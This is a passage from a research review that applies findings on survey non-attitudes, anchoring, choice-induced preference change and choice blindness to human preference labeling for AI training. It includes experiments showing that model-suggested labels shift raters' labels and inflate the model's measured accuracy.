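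Researchers can make this kind of correction when they have three interviews. Treat each answer as a true opinion plus a random error. Let R be the reliability of the question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from true opinions. Let S₁ be the correlation between people's true opinions in the first and second interviews, and S₂ the same for the second and third. Errors weaken every observed correlation by the same factor, R, while real changes accumulate over time. Suppose the observed correlations are 0.40, 0.40 and, between the first and third interviews, 0.38:

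R × S₁ = 0.40

R × S₂ = 0.40

R × S₁ × S₂ = 0.38

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives R = 0.16 / 0.38, or about 0.42. The stability of true opinions over two years is then 0.40 / 0.42, or about 0.95, so they appear almost fixed even though the observed correlation is only 0.40.

The calculation assumes that the question is equally reliable each time, that errors in one interview are unrelated to errors in the next, and that opinions in the first interview affect those in the third only through those in the second. It also assumes that everyone has a true opinion, so it treats any part of an answer that does not persist as error.

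This last assumption is the one in dispute. In the imaginary public, 30% have fixed opinions, evenly divided, and 70% toss coins. All three correlations are 0.30, so R is 0.30 and the estimated stability is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1. After the correction, opinions therefore appear perfectly stable, even though most people in this public have no opinion.

In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) avoid such corrections because the corrections count noise from any source as measurement error. They compare different people's answers to the same questions. If the wording of a question makes answers waver, everyone's answers should waver to a similar degree.

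In one panel, 475 Americans answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging the four answers, which reduces random error, raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 for a single question to 0.61. The researchers also checked whether people could say which presidential candidate was further left on each issue. The correlation for the averaged answers was 0.88 among people who got all four right in both years, but 0.36 among those who got none right. Across their surveys, the researchers estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

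This is strong evidence that vague wording is not the full explanation. Earlier studies mostly compared people by general political knowledge, which made little difference here. The correlation was 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable fifth.

But stable answers don't always reflect considered values. People who knew the candidates' positions gave stable answers mainly when they agreed with their own party. Freeder and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have made up an answer each time they were asked, with their party's position coming to mind first.

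Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations as the main cause. They asked people the same two-option question twice within a single survey, with other questions in between. The options were usually two profiles, such as political candidates, each described by a list of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their choice. In four experiments, improving the wording made no significant difference. Putting the same cue before the question both times did not help much either, although many other considerations could still vary.

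Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness inherent in human decisions. The 23% figure alone cannot establish this, because 23% of people would switch either if 46% chose at random and the rest always chose the same way, or if everyone had a preference and chose in line with it 87% of the time.

Jenke and King therefore rely on other evidence, including experiments in which they taught people which option was probably better for them and still found a large random component. These experiments show that people can waver when they know what they prefer, but some people who waver may have had no preference to begin with.

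### From survey questions to pairs of answers

A rater comparing two chatbot answers has more information than someone asked about the Public Affairs Act, because both answers are on the screen. If one answer is rude or fails to address the question, the rater can see that and will probably dislike it, even if they have never thought about chatbots before. Pure non-attitudes should therefore be less common in labeling than in surveys about obscure laws.

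Concrete options do not make choices stable, however. Respondents in Jenke and King's surveys could also see the profiles in full, and nearly a quarter still reversed their choice. Raters also can't always judge what they read. Someone who cannot tell which of two explanations of a drug interaction is correct may prefer the one that sounds more careful, much like supporting the Monetary Control Act because of its name. The preference for careful writing is real, but the label records it as a judgment about the medical answer. At the other extreme, Ghafouri and colleagues mention generic greetings, which raters must still rate despite having hardly anything to base a preference on.

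Achen's complaint about vague questions also applies here. Developers often ask which answer is more "helpful", and Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Letting raters abstain would not solve this, since they all have a view. The developer would have to ask a clearer question.

Letting raters abstain matters most when many of them have no view. Suppose 30 of 100 raters firmly prefer the direct answer about Kanye, and the other 70 have no preference but must choose. If the 70 choose at random, the direct answer gets 65% of the clicks. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a score gap of 0.62, the same as if all 100 raters mildly preferred directness.

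Suppose the balanced answer is longer, and raters without a view pick the longer answer 75% of the time. The balanced answer then gets 52.5% of the clicks and the higher score, although every rater who had a preference wanted the other answer.

A "can't judge" button would fix this if all 70 used it. The survey evidence suggests that many would, but some would choose an answer anyway. It also suggests keeping that button separate from "about equal", so that raters who are torn don't have to share an option with raters who have no view. A developer could then treat "about equal" clicks as evidence that the scores should be close, and leave "can't judge" clicks out of training.

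## Experiments that show people a number or a model's answer first

People with no settled view need something to base their answer on, and a number or verdict they have just seen is easy to use. Psychologists call its influence on their judgment anchoring. In most anchoring experiments, the number is irrelevant to the question, so any influence is clearly a mistake. With a model's suggested label, it is harder to tell whether the influence is a mistake, because the label may be right.

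### Prices that followed a Social Security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MIT business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, such as $25 for 25. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to be honest.

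Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, the correlation between digits and offers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Yet the students largely agreed on which of two related products was worth more, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

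Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that shoppers start with a range of acceptable prices, not an exact figure. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. She could say yes or no to the ordinary wine at $25. If she says yes, the better wine must be worth more than $25 to her, and the prices she names next have to be consistent with that answer. A student with the same ranges and the digits 07 commits herself to much less by saying yes, so she can then name a much lower price.

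Someone who saw only one student's prices would find that she pays more for better wine, and might conclude that she already knew what each bottle was worth to her.

### Pricing an unpleasant noise

Students may partly remember what wine costs in a shop, so the next experiments used something with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. In one experiment, 132 people heard the noise for 30 seconds. One group then said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, a second group considered 50 cents, and a third was not asked. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each duration.

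People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. Every group asked for more money to listen to longer noises. If practice helps people discover a preference they already have, as Charles Plott proposed, the amounts the groups asked for should have converged as they gained experience. There was no sign of convergence after nine rounds.

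The starting point mattered in a version of the experiment with longer noises. One group priced 100 seconds of noise first, then 300, then 600, and another group went in the opposite order. The first prices were fairly close, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600, though one noise lasted six times as long as the other. Both groups then adjusted sensibly for length. The group that began with the short noise ended at $7.15 for 600 seconds, and the other group ended at $2.01 for 100 seconds. People therefore priced the same 600 seconds of noise at $5.16 when it came first and $7.15 when it came last.

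Ariely and colleagues think that the first decision "imprints" a value that later decisions follow. To test this, they played 44 people three different noises, paired with prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. For the third noise, people who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, although the most recent price should have pulled them the other way. Everyone had seen all three prices by then, so the order should not have mattered if people had treated the prices as information about what the noises were worth.

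The effect also persisted when people bid against each other. When groups of six to eight competed in an auction to be paid for listening to noises, bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had seen a high number still bid well above groups that had seen a low one. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the high groups and 8 cents in the low ones. Raters who compare notes could likewise settle on a shared standard that depends on where they happened to start.

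### Scores and choices

In one group, people's Social Security digits strongly affected the price they put on the noise but had no detectable effect on how they then ranked it against other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. The people who had heard three noises also chose between hearing one again and having a finger squeezed painfully in a vise. The noise was chosen by 72% of those who had started with the low price and 64% of those who had started with the high one, but with 44 people this difference could easily be chance.

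Anchors can also affect choices that depend on a quantity. In the last experiment, 59 people considered whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or listen to the noise. Half first considered one minute of noise and half considered three minutes. They then chose between the drink and noises of many lengths. On average, the first group preferred the noise to the drink if it lasted up to 82 seconds, and the second group if it lasted up to 162 seconds.

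For labeling, this suggests that an irrelevant number affects scores more than it affects choices. Suppose a rater sees a sample answer marked 90 out of 100 and then scores both answers about Kanye 15 points higher than they otherwise would have. The rater would still choose the same answer. But asking raters to choose doesn't protect against influence if they first see a verdict on which answer is better.

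### The weaker record since 2003

Later experiments on prices have found smaller effects on average, and some have found none. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes how Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the product experiment using numbers from a computer. The numbers had no significant effect on people's offers for any of six products.

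Yoon and colleagues tried to find out why. In their first experiment, with 116 students, they compared Social Security digits with numbers drawn from a deck of cards, and classroom sessions with laboratory ones. Raising the number by one dollar raised the average offer by 19 cents. In the second, they varied whether students thought they were taking part in a class exercise or in research. In the third, each product came with its own number, and some people first recalled what they had paid for similar things. Anchoring appeared in all three experiments, and none of these variations significantly changed it.

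The size of the effect depended on whether the numbers fell among prices people might plausibly pay. For a wireless keyboard, $25 was higher than about a quarter of offers and $75 was higher than about nine-tenths. For a box of chocolates, both were higher than at least nine-tenths of offers. Someone who finds both prices absurd has little reason to react differently to them. In the failed experiment, the numbers overlapped less with people's offers than in the other studies, which could explain part of the failure but not all of it.

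Yoon and colleagues combine 30 results for individual products from five studies and estimate an average correlation of 0.27 between the number and the price. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, reach the same figure from a larger set of 53 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. The number therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices (0.27 squared). This effect is moderate, and much smaller than those Ariely and colleagues found.

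The results of the 53 studies vary far more than chance would explain. The average correlation was 0.21 when the number was openly random, 0.28 when experimenters gave a fixed number without explaining it, and 0.42 when the number was somewhat relevant to the item, such as a price that another person had supposedly paid. Numbers on a different scale from the answer, such as a tax rate shown before a question about dollars, had a weak effect that could have been zero. Effects were somewhat smaller in studies where people's answers had real financial consequences, but this difference disappeared once Li and colleagues accounted for the studies' other features.

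An experiment at the University of Amsterdam made it especially obvious that the price people saw first was random. Each of 316 people received a bottle of wine and rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price, so that a six and a four became €6.40. They said whether they would sell the wine for that price and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with lower rolls asked for €5.79, a difference that could be due to chance. Each extra euro on the dice raised the asking price by an estimated 2 cents, with a confidence interval from a 10-cent fall to a 14-cent rise. The top of that interval is below the 19 cents that Yoon and colleagues found, although they studied buying instead of selling.

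The Amsterdam experimenters concluded that anchors change valuations mainly when people think the number is informative. Some evidence supports this even for Social Security numbers, which seem irrelevant. Yoon and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants said they had considered the digits informative.

But the conclusion depends partly on which numbers count as obviously random. When the Amsterdam team reviewed other experiments, they found no effect where the number was clearly uninformative and a sizable effect elsewhere. They classed the numbers in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues as possibly informative, because the instructions left open a link between the number and the item's price. In the first of those experiments, however, students drew their number from a deck of 100 cards, and probably few of them took it as a hint about the price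 of a keyboard. The number still affected them about as much as Social Security digits affected others.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers anchoring in judgments of all kinds, not just prices. In 1,280 comparisons between a high and a low anchor, the groups' average answers differed by 0.825 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the high number would give a higher answer than about 80% of those who saw the low one. The effect remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Here too, it is smaller or absent when the number is random or measures something different from the answer.

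In that body of work, studies that use incentives also find weaker effects. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives made no difference. The weaker effects may therefore come from other differences between the studies, and it would be unwise to rely on paying raters for careful work as a solution.

The disagreement over dice and cards has limited bearing on AI labeling, because a model's suggested label concerns the item on the screen, uses the same scale as the rater's answer and comes from a system the rater may consider competent. In the studies of prices, relevant numbers like this had the strongest effect. But a sensible person might also follow a relevant suggestion for good reasons.

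### Tagging with a model's suggestions on the screen

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's labels first affects the labels people give. Their main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations held in New York in 2022 about community support and vaccine decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal". Raters recruited online read each excerpt and selected every theme that applied, or none.

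A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of GPT-4's choices below the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list with a heading identifying the tags as coming from AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the interface. Each rater worked under one condition and usually labeled 20 excerpts. Five people labeled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted as the group's label if at least three of them selected it.

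The researchers repeated part of the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. In total, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

Without help, the majority selected 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. With GPT-4's choices on the screen, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how they appeared. The gap was also large under stricter definitions of a group label:

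| Raters out of five who had to select a theme | Share of GPT-4's themes, raters unaided | Share of GPT-4's themes, raters shown them | Share of Llama's themes, raters shown them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Raters who knew the suggestions came from AI found them about as helpful as those who did not. Highlighting had the clearest effect on unanimity, with all five raters endorsing 38% of GPT-4's themes.

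The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, majorities found only 4 excerpts in which someone gave "Basing decisions on data" as a motive, the fewest for any personal motive on the list. With suggestions shown as text, majorities found 19, and the motive tied for second place. A health department planning a vaccination campaign could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

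Raters took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Raters with suggestions felt more confident. They also did about as well as the control group on test questions, so they had not simply stopped reading. But nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on the answers to those questions, so raters could pass them and still rely on the model whenever an excerpt was ambiguous.

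### How the model's measured accuracy rose

Researchers often use human labels as the answer key for testing a model. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. Suppose the model and the raters who make the key each apply a theme to 10 excerpts, and 5 of those excerpts are the same. Both shares are one half, so the F1 score is 0.5. If the raters see the model's choices, adopt three of them, and drop three of their own that the model didn't choose, 8 excerpts match and the score rises to 0.8.

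In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the labels of unaided raters and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were identical in both calculations, so the score rose only because the human labels were different. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

The increase varied by theme. It was largest for health education by community organizations, where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

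Schroeder and colleagues point out that many systems now have a model label the data first and a person approve the result, which can let a model influence the labels used to test it. Labels made this way could also become training data, and a model trained on them would partly learn to agree with the model that suggested them.

### Why agreement rises as well

Agreement among raters is usually evidence that their labels are correct. If five people work separately and all choose the same theme, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. If all five can see the same suggestion, their agreement no longer gives this reassurance, because the suggestion could have led them all to the same mistake.

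If five raters working alone each have a 50% chance of applying a theme to a borderline excerpt, a majority will apply it half the time, and all five will apply it only 3% of the time. If the model suggests the theme, and each rater has a 50% chance of following the suggestion and otherwise decides as before, each is 75% likely to apply it. A majority will then apply it 90% of the time, and all five will apply it 24% of the time.

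Agreement would have risen just as much if the software had picked its suggestions by tossing a coin, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the theme fits the excerpt. Majority voting can also enlarge an influence. Here, the suggestion made each person 25 percentage points more likely to apply the theme and the majority 40 points more likely. Hiring more raters would make this worse, because the majority of a larger group would follow the suggestion even more reliably.

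Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers who treat agreement as a sign of quality need a reason to think the model's judgment is better than the raters'. Evidence for that would have to come from outside the assisted labels, for example from experts who had not seen the model's suggestions. If researchers collected each rater's answer before showing the model's, they would at least have a record of how much the raters agreed without it.

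Using a second model offers only limited protection. Llama scored 0.62 when GPT-4's labels served as the answer key, compared with 0.44 against the labels of unaided people. The two models have much in common that the raters don't share, so many raters would still move in the same direction if half saw one model's suggestions and half saw the other's.

### Information or anchoring

Some of the shift toward the model's labels may have been improvement. Excerpts could be several sentences long, raters had 20 themes to consider, and agreement among unaided raters in a trial run was low to moderate. A rater could easily miss a passing remark about vaccine data, notice it when the suggestion appeared, and correctly add the theme. If this happened often, GPT-4 correctly labeled many of the 15 extra excerpts that the unaided majority had missed.

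The other possibility is that GPT-4 applied the theme more loosely than the community workers who devised it, and raters accepted its answers. Schroeder and colleagues suspect this happened with health education, where GPT-4 and the unaided raters differed widely. A model's interpretation of a theme can be reasonable and still differ from what the people who wrote the list wanted to count.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by planting some wrong suggestions. People who treat suggestions as information to check should accept many of the good ones and reject most of the bad ones, while people who are anchored should move toward both. The experiment used only the models' real output, so it shows how far labels moved but not how much of the movement was error. Its raters were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts,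 or people with ties to the community, might resist the suggestions more.

The raters were also tagging themes rather than choosing between two chatbot answers, and this difference matters. A question about what a speaker meant has better and worse answers, and a model's answer might include something the rater missed. This is also true of some comparisons, such as between two explanations of a drug interaction. But when a developer wants to know which answer about Kanye a rater prefers, the model has no better information than the rater does. It can still help by pointing out a sentence the rater overlooked, but if the rater switches answers only because the model recommended one, the label becomes a less accurate record of the rater's preference, even if the recommended answer is excellent.

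For this reason, the figures for tagging should not be applied to preference labels. People might defer less when the question is about their own taste, or more if the two answers are nearly equal and they welcome something that settles the choice.

### Whether people's views move too

A rater who accepts GPT-4's suggestion that an excerpt expresses mistrust may agree with it or may just want to finish the task, and the label is the same either way. Raters who saw suggestions reported understanding the community's concerns better, but that does not measure what they believed. The experiment did not test raters again later without suggestions, so it could not detect a lasting change.

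Experiments on writing assistants come closer to such a test because they measure attitudes separately from the writing task. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language model set up to suggest text for one side. Their posts leaned toward the model's side, and so did their answers to a later attitude survey. In later experiments on other social issues, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The shift was larger when suggestions appeared as people wrote than when they just read similar text.

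The survey is better evidence of changed views than a changed label would be, because it was not part of the writing task. But it was taken soon after writing, so it cannot show that the change lasts. People might also have given answers that fit what they had just written, which would be a response shift.

Writing is also more demanding than labeling. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence puts an argument into a post under their own name. That gives them more reason than a click would to infer that they hold the view (self-perception) or to adopt it to stay consistent (dissonance). A suggested label usually contains no argument. The results on writing make it plausible that model suggestions could change raters' views, but they are a poor guide to how much.

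### When a model writes every option

Raters who compare chatbot answers often see no suggested verdict, but a model has usually written all the answers. The model therefore affects what raters can choose without recommending a choice. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment cannot measure this kind of influence, because people wrote the list of themes and every group chose from the same list.

One consequence is that some preferences go unrecorded. Suppose a rater would most like a one-sentence answer about Kanye, would accept a balanced one, and dislikes long, evasive ones. If the model produces only a balanced answer and an evasive one, the rater will choose the balanced one. The choice is accurate and the rater's preferences have not changed, but the developer never learns that the rater would prefer a one-sentence answer, however many people label that pair.

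The options can also change which qualities people notice. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two imaginary politicians. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged them separately favored the first, probably because it is hard to say whether 1,000 jobs is a lot. People who saw them side by side could easily see the difference in jobs, and they favored the second.

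Something similar could happen with chatbot answers. If both answers are polite and cautious, a rater has no reason to think about caution and may choose based on length or layout. If a blunt answer is added, caution becomes the most noticeable difference. The rater's tastes could be the same both times, but a reward model trained on the rater's choices would learn to weight different features.

Another study that Ariely and colleagues discuss shows that people judge amounts relative to the others they see. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for smaller and larger quantities of goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference in price was 2.5 times as large when the same person valued both quantities as when different people valued each. Frederick and Fischhoff expected valuations in general to depend much more on where a quantity falls within the range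 shown than on which range the researcher picked. By the same reasoning, a rater who sees only long answers could reward the shortest without revealing that all of them were too long.

Over many comparisons, the range of answers shown could also shift a rater's standards. After a hundred pairs of cautious answers, a mildly cautious one may start to seem direct. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some raters to pairs written only by one model, and others to pairs that included answers by people or very different models. Both groups would then judge the same new pairs. If their choices differed, that would show that the earlier options had affected later choices. If the groups still differed a month later when judging answers outside the task, that would be evidence of a lasting change.

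## Experiments on how answering affects later preferences

A rater who clicks on one of two chatbot answers may then like that answer more because they chose it. Psychologists have looked for this effect since the 1950s, usually with art prints, vacation destinations or photographs of faces. For about fifty years, though, their standard experiment could show the effect even when nobody's preferences had changed.

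### Rate, choose, rate again

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, choose between two that they had rated about the same, and then rate everything again. After such a choice, the chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. The spread is the rise plus the fall. If a chosen toaster goes from 5 to 5.5 and a rejected lamp from 5 to 4.7, the spread is 0.8.

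Brehm's method, the free-choice experiment, became a standard demonstration of dissonance reduction. Researchers used it to study choices between jobs, posters and smells, and tested amnesia patients, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) cites a review that put the average effect at 0.61 standard deviations.

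In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that a spread can appear even when people's liking hasn't changed. Suppose someone's true liking for two prints is 6 and 4 out of 10, but they mistakenly rate both 5. When they have to choose, they take the print they like more. If their second ratings are accurate, they rate the chosen print 6 and the rejected print 4. The spread is 2, although they like each print as much as before.

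The false effect arises because researchers use the choice to decide which print counts as "chosen", and people mostly choose what they already like. Its size depends on how closely choices follow liking. If the person picked the print they liked more only 80% of the time, the average spread would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2, and if they chose by tossing a coin, it would be zero.

Similar reasoning undermines an experiment on children and monkeys that Chen and Risen discuss. The experimenters found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected one against the third. Children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, well below the 50% that the experimenters expected if choosing had no effect. But suppose the child has slight preferences among the stickers, A, B and C. A child who picks A over B probably ranks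 them ABC, ACB or CAB. C is ahead of B in two of those three orders, so a child whose tastes never change should take B only about a third of the time.

A comparison group that rates everything twice without choosing does not solve the problem. About a quarter of choosers pick the item they first rated lower, and researchers commonly left these people out of the analysis. They could not exclude the same kind of people from the comparison group, because they did not know what anyone in it would have chosen. Comparing hard choices with easy ones does not help either. Izuma and Murayama simulated people whose true preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected items still moved clearly apart after hard choices and hardly at all after easy ones, which is the same pattern dissonance theory predicts.

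Chen and Risen also offered a general mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) refuted it in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, but agreed that a spread can sometimes appear without any change in preference.

### Putting the choice last

To correct for the problem, Chen and Risen found out what people in the comparison group would have chosen. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Before the second ranking, half of them chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The other half made this choice afterward. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking, and by 1.75 places among those who chose after it, even though their choice could not have caused the change. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But when Chen and Risen analyzed the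 data the old way, leaving out choosers who had picked the print they first ranked lower, they got a statistically significant effect.

These students made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked, so they may have felt little need to justify any single choice. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice came before the second ranking and 0.94 when it came after. About half of the apparent effect was therefore an artifact, and the rest was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

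*Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014) used the same kind of control with pictures of vacation destinations, which people rated from 1 to 8. When they rated the pictures again, 24 people saw a reminder such as "you chose it" and another 24 did not. Choosing added 0.64 points to the spread with reminders and 0.25 points without them. Without reminders, the effect appeared only for pairs where people remembered what they had chosen.

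A reminder makes it easy to give an answer that looks consistent, so part of the larger effect may be a response shift. Similarly, a labeling page that shows raters their earlier choices could make their labels more consistent without making their preferences firmer. The memory result is harder to interpret, because people may better remember choices they already felt strongly about.

Another solution is to make people believe they made a choice that their tastes could not have influenced. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two vacation destinations, which they said would flash on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense strings of letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) found a similar effect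 with faces. Salti and colleagues point out that in Sharot's experiment only the ratings of chosen destinations changed reliably, and the full spread was not statistically significant.

Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that addressed the objection and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the earlier figure. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 such studies, covering 2,191 people, and estimated an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing therefore does seem to change how much people say they like things, though perhaps two-thirds as much as psychologists believed before 2010.

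### When choosing had no effect

People's ratings can change without their later choices changing. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested choices directly, using lotteries that paid real money. One lottery gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. People first saw a lottery like this next to either a plainly worse version, such as one with only a 27% chance of the larger prize, or a plainly better one. The researchers could thus decide at random, without deception, whether a person would choose or reject the lottery, and nearly everyone chose as intended.

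Everyone then made eight choices, each between an original lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. People who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and people who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The analysis excluded 132 people who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once, leaving 586.

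This is good evidence that choosing something does not by itself make people prefer it, at least when the options are clear sums of money. It is weaker evidence about dissonance, because nobody gives up anything of value by rejecting a plainly worse lottery. An effect is more likely when a rater chooses between two decent answers about Kanye, because the rater gives up something of value and has only a vague idea of how good each answer is.

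Some of the change may also happen before people choose. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly, mostly for their taste. When the person has to choose between them, taste doesn't favor either one, so they consider health and pick the orange. If they still have health in mind when they rate the two snacks again, the orange gets the higher rating. In this account, people form the preference while comparing the options, and the choice only reflects it.

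Putting the choice last cannot distinguish an effect of comparing the items from an effect of choosing, because people who choose before the second rating have also compared the items before it. Choices about nonsense strings isolate the effect of believing one has chosen, since there is nothing to compare. Labeling involves both comparing and choosing, because raters have to compare the answers to choose one. The distinction would matter to a developer who hoped to avoid changing raters' preferences by collecting something other than clicks, since raters would still have to compare the answers.

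### Tests a week or more later

Most of the experiments above took the second rating within the same session. In another study, Sharot and colleagues asked people to rate vacation destinations again about three years after choosing between them. The comparison group chose only after the final ratings, so its choices came about three years later than the other group's. Izuma and Murayama object that choices made so far apart may differ in how much random error they contain, which would change the size of the artifact. They also note that the study did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at three years.

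Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, found a change in preferences after a week in an experiment that avoids the statistical problem. Twenty-three people smelled and rated 20 odors. Before smelling each odor again, they decided whether to pay five Swiss francs for it, and they had to pay for exactly half of the odors. They did not know which odor was coming, so their payments could not reflect their tastes.

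Coppin and colleagues expected dissonance when someone had paid for a bad smell, so they analyzed only the half of the odors that each person had first rated least pleasant. Ratings of these odors became more favorable when people had paid for them than when they had not, both in the same session and a week later. In a memory test at the end of the first session, people did no better than chance at saying which odors they had paid for, so they were probably not trying to appear consistent.

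The experiment measured the right thing at the right time, but its sample of 23 people is small for such a surprising finding. It also tested the effect of spending money on an unknown smell, whereas raters judge two answers they have already read.

### Defending a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then asked people to explain their choice, but sometimes secretly presented the rejected face as the chosen one. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

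In a 2014 follow-up, people who had received this false feedback became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected but wrongly believed they had chosen when they later saw the pair again. Chen and Risen's objection cannot explain this, because any hidden preference should have led people to choose the other face again.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried the method on voters in the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 election. People marked on a 100-millimeter line how strongly they intended to vote for the left-wing or the right-wing coalition, then gave their opinions on 12 issues that divided the two. While they answered, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favored the opposite side, then stuck it over the original answers. On average, this changed 6.8 of the 12 answers, so someone who wanted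 a higher gasoline tax might have to explain why they wanted a lower one.

People corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers to show which coalition they favored, and 92% of people accepted a total that contradicted their original position. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimeters toward the side that the altered answers favored. Among 47 people whose answers the experimenter had not altered, it moved 1.7 millimeters.

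Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the 113 people in the altered group were willing to consider switching coalitions. That figure is generous, since it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 10% went from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other. The experimenters revealed the trick at the end of the session, so nobody knows whether these changes would have lasted until election day. *Depolarizing American voters* likewise found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

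Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling participants that some of their answers had been altered. In the first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements, such as one proposing free homework help for all elementary school students. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, including two that the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants, chosen at random, only had to read out their answers, while the rest also had to explain them. Participants could change any answer they thought was wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

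Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later. In both groups, attitudes had moved toward the altered answers and were still different after a week. The change was considerably larger among people who had explained their answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

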